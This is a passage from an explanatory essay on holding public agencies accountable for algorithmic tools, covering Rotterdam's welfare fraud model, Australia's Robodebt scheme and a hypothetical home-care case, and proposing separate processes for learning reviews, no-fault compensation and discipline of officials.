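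The journalists could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others, because the city withheld the results of past investigations. If young people did break the rules more often, some difference in scores would be accurate, though the city might still decide that using age was unfair. The city's own tests showed that the model was only 50 percent better at finding fraud than random selection. Random checks found a breach in about 21 percent of cases, so the model would have found one in roughly 32 percent, and most of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong.

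Rotterdam deserves some credit for ending its use of the model in 2021, after its own checks found bias that it could not remove. It was also the only one of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted to give them this much access. But the city had written code to test for unequal treatment and did not use it.

Journalists should not have to depend on a city's goodwill or mistakes to investigate its model. They do not always need real people's records, since the Rotterdam tests mostly gave similar results with artificial data. A city could publish its model with artificial records and let an auditor examine the real ones in confidence. The table lists the powers that different investigators need.

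| Investigator | Powers needed | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Investigate without a complaint; search an agency's records directly, including legal advice; require a written response to findings by a set date | The Ombudsman's staff could have read the 2014 Robodebt advice without relying on Wilson |
| Auditor | Run test cases; see past results; reassess a random sample of people; inspect the supplier's work | An auditor could have measured Rotterdam's error rate for each group |
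| Court | Order disclosure; rule on a method even if the agency concedes the case; apply the ruling to everyone affected | The first Federal Court challenge could have decided whether Robodebt was legal |
| Journalist | Obtain test results and a usable copy of the model by a legal deadline; handle data in the public interest without prosecution | The Rotterdam tests might have taken months instead of years |

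If an agency gives journalists a copy of its fraud model, some people could use it to avoid detection. The agency could reasonably delay releasing the latest version for a year, provided an auditor had already tested it. There is little reason to delay releasing a home-care tool like Ruth Keane's, because the risk of cheating is small.

### Does the threat of punishment make officials careful?

Investigators can find out who did what, but people disagree about what should happen to those responsible. Schmitz and Bryson think officials need something to lose, and there is good evidence that the risk of detection changes behaviour. In a 2007 study of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4 to 100 percent reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Avis, Ferraz and Finan found in 2018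 that Brazilian municipalities were less corrupt after an audit, and attributed most of the reduction to fear of legal consequences.

Both studies were about corruption, which is mostly deliberate, as when a builder steals cement. A supervisor with forty files who overlooks the notes about an old woman's falls does not do so deliberately. A severe penalty might make her open more files, but she still would not have time to read them.

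People who work in aviation safety tend to worry more about unreported mistakes than reported ones. In 2001 Denmark protected air traffic controllers from punishment for incidents they reported, except in cases of gross negligence. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. This strongly suggests that managers had not been hearing about most incidents, though it doesn't prove that flying became safer. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital wards similarly found that better-led teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses felt able to discuss them. With so few wards, the evidence is only suggestive.

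Eileen Munro, who reviewed England's child protection system in 2011, argued that inquiries into children's deaths had too often found that a professional failed to follow a procedure, without explaining why. The usual response was to add another procedure, so social workers spent more time protecting themselves and less with families. She recommended studying how workload, tools and supervision had made the failure likely.

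The death of Peter Connelly in London shows how hard it is to measure this effect. After the case became a national scandal in 2008, a minister had Sharon Shoesmith, the head of the local children's services, removed from her post. Applications to take children into care in England rose by about a third in the following financial year. Social workers may have been removing children unnecessarily out of fear, or acting on neglect they would previously have tolerated. In 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that Shoesmith's removal was unlawful because she had not had a fair chance to respond.

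In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes three ways officials try to avoid blame. They can manage the story with excuses or well-timed announcements. They can change who is formally in charge, for example by outsourcing the work. They can also choose policies that are easy to defend, such as a rigid rule that leaves no individual judgement to criticise. An algorithm from an outside supplier can help with all three, since the agency can present it as objective, blame the supplier and forbid staff to override the result. Hood does not think avoiding blame is always harmful, because it can also make officials check their work and clarify who is responsible for what.

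Officials in the Robodebt scheme seem to have had plenty to lose, but warning that averaging was illegal carried an immediate risk, while keeping quiet might lead to an inquiry many years later. Monash Lens argues that senior Australian officials on fixed-term contracts fear for their jobs and try to please ministers, which makes frank advice harder to give. Heavier penalties for mistakes could give officials even more reason to hide them. Penalising officials who conceal warnings and protecting those who give them would make honesty the safer choice.

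### Separating learning, compensation and discipline

Each side of this dispute has good evidence, but about a different kind of conduct. One proposal therefore separates three tasks that a single inquiry often combines. A learning review would establish why the harm happened, a compensation scheme would pay people regardless of who was at fault, and a disciplinary process would deal only with concealment or recklessness.

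In a learning review, staff need to know that their employer can't use what they say against them. The protection should cover their statements but not existing emails, logs or reports, because otherwise a guilty official could make a document unusable by handing it over. The anti-corruption commission's investigation shows the drawback of this protection, since Withnell's and Wilson's admissions helped to establish the truth but could not be used to convict them. For most faults in a care tool, the protection is still worth having. Someone from outside the agency should lead the review and publish the changes it requires, with deadlines, so that managers can't use the review to hide what went wrong.

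Compensation should not have to wait for an investigation or sanctions. New Zealand has covered accidental injuries regardless of fault since 1974, and in return people there mostly can't sue over them. Since 2005, patients injured by medical treatment have not had to prove that anyone made an error. A care agency could adopt a similar rule for wrong results. If Keane should have had 12 hours of help a week but got six for five weeks, she missed 30 hours. At $70 an hour, the agency would owe her $2,100 as soon as it corrected her level, whether the error came from the questionnaire, the software or the caseworker.

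Her broken hip is harder to compensate, because she might have fallen even with more help. The agency could pay a fixed sum if the missing help would probably have covered the time and activity in which she was hurt, and she could still claim more in court. Harm such as anxiety is even harder to value. SBS News reports that Holmes thought a special compensation scheme for Robodebt would be impractical. By then, officials would have had to assess hundreds of thousands of people with very different losses. An agency that sets compensation rates before it launches a tool, and keeps good records, would find this much easier.

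Compensating people without proof of fault could make managers careless if the money came from someone else's budget. But taking it all from the home-care budget would leave less for other clients' care. A central fund could pay, while the agency published the amount paid out for each AI tool and had to explain any increase to auditors.

Discipline would then depend on what an official knew and did, not on how badly somebody was hurt. Recklessness here means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead without a good reason. The table applies this to different versions of Keane's case.

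| Conduct | Response |
|---|---|
| The caseworker truthfully records how Keane walks in the morning | No discipline; the learning review examines the questionnaire |
| The supervisor misses the notes because she has forty files | No discipline; the head of operations must reduce the workload |
| The programme head reads only the summary of the supplier's report and misses the warning | Training, or a different job if he repeats the mistake |
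| The programme head reads the warning and launches the tool anyway, without telling anyone | Discipline for recklessness |
| The programme head deletes the report after Keane falls | Discipline for concealment, and possibly prosecution |

The third row is the most controversial. Keane's family might reasonably feel that an official who didn't read a report about frail people deserves more than training. Supporters of punishment could add that the rule rewards officials for not reading, since they can't knowingly ignore a warning they haven't seen. An agency can deal with this by requiring the programme head to sign a statement that he has read the full report. If he signs without reading it, the agency can discipline him for making a false statement, even if nobody is hurt.
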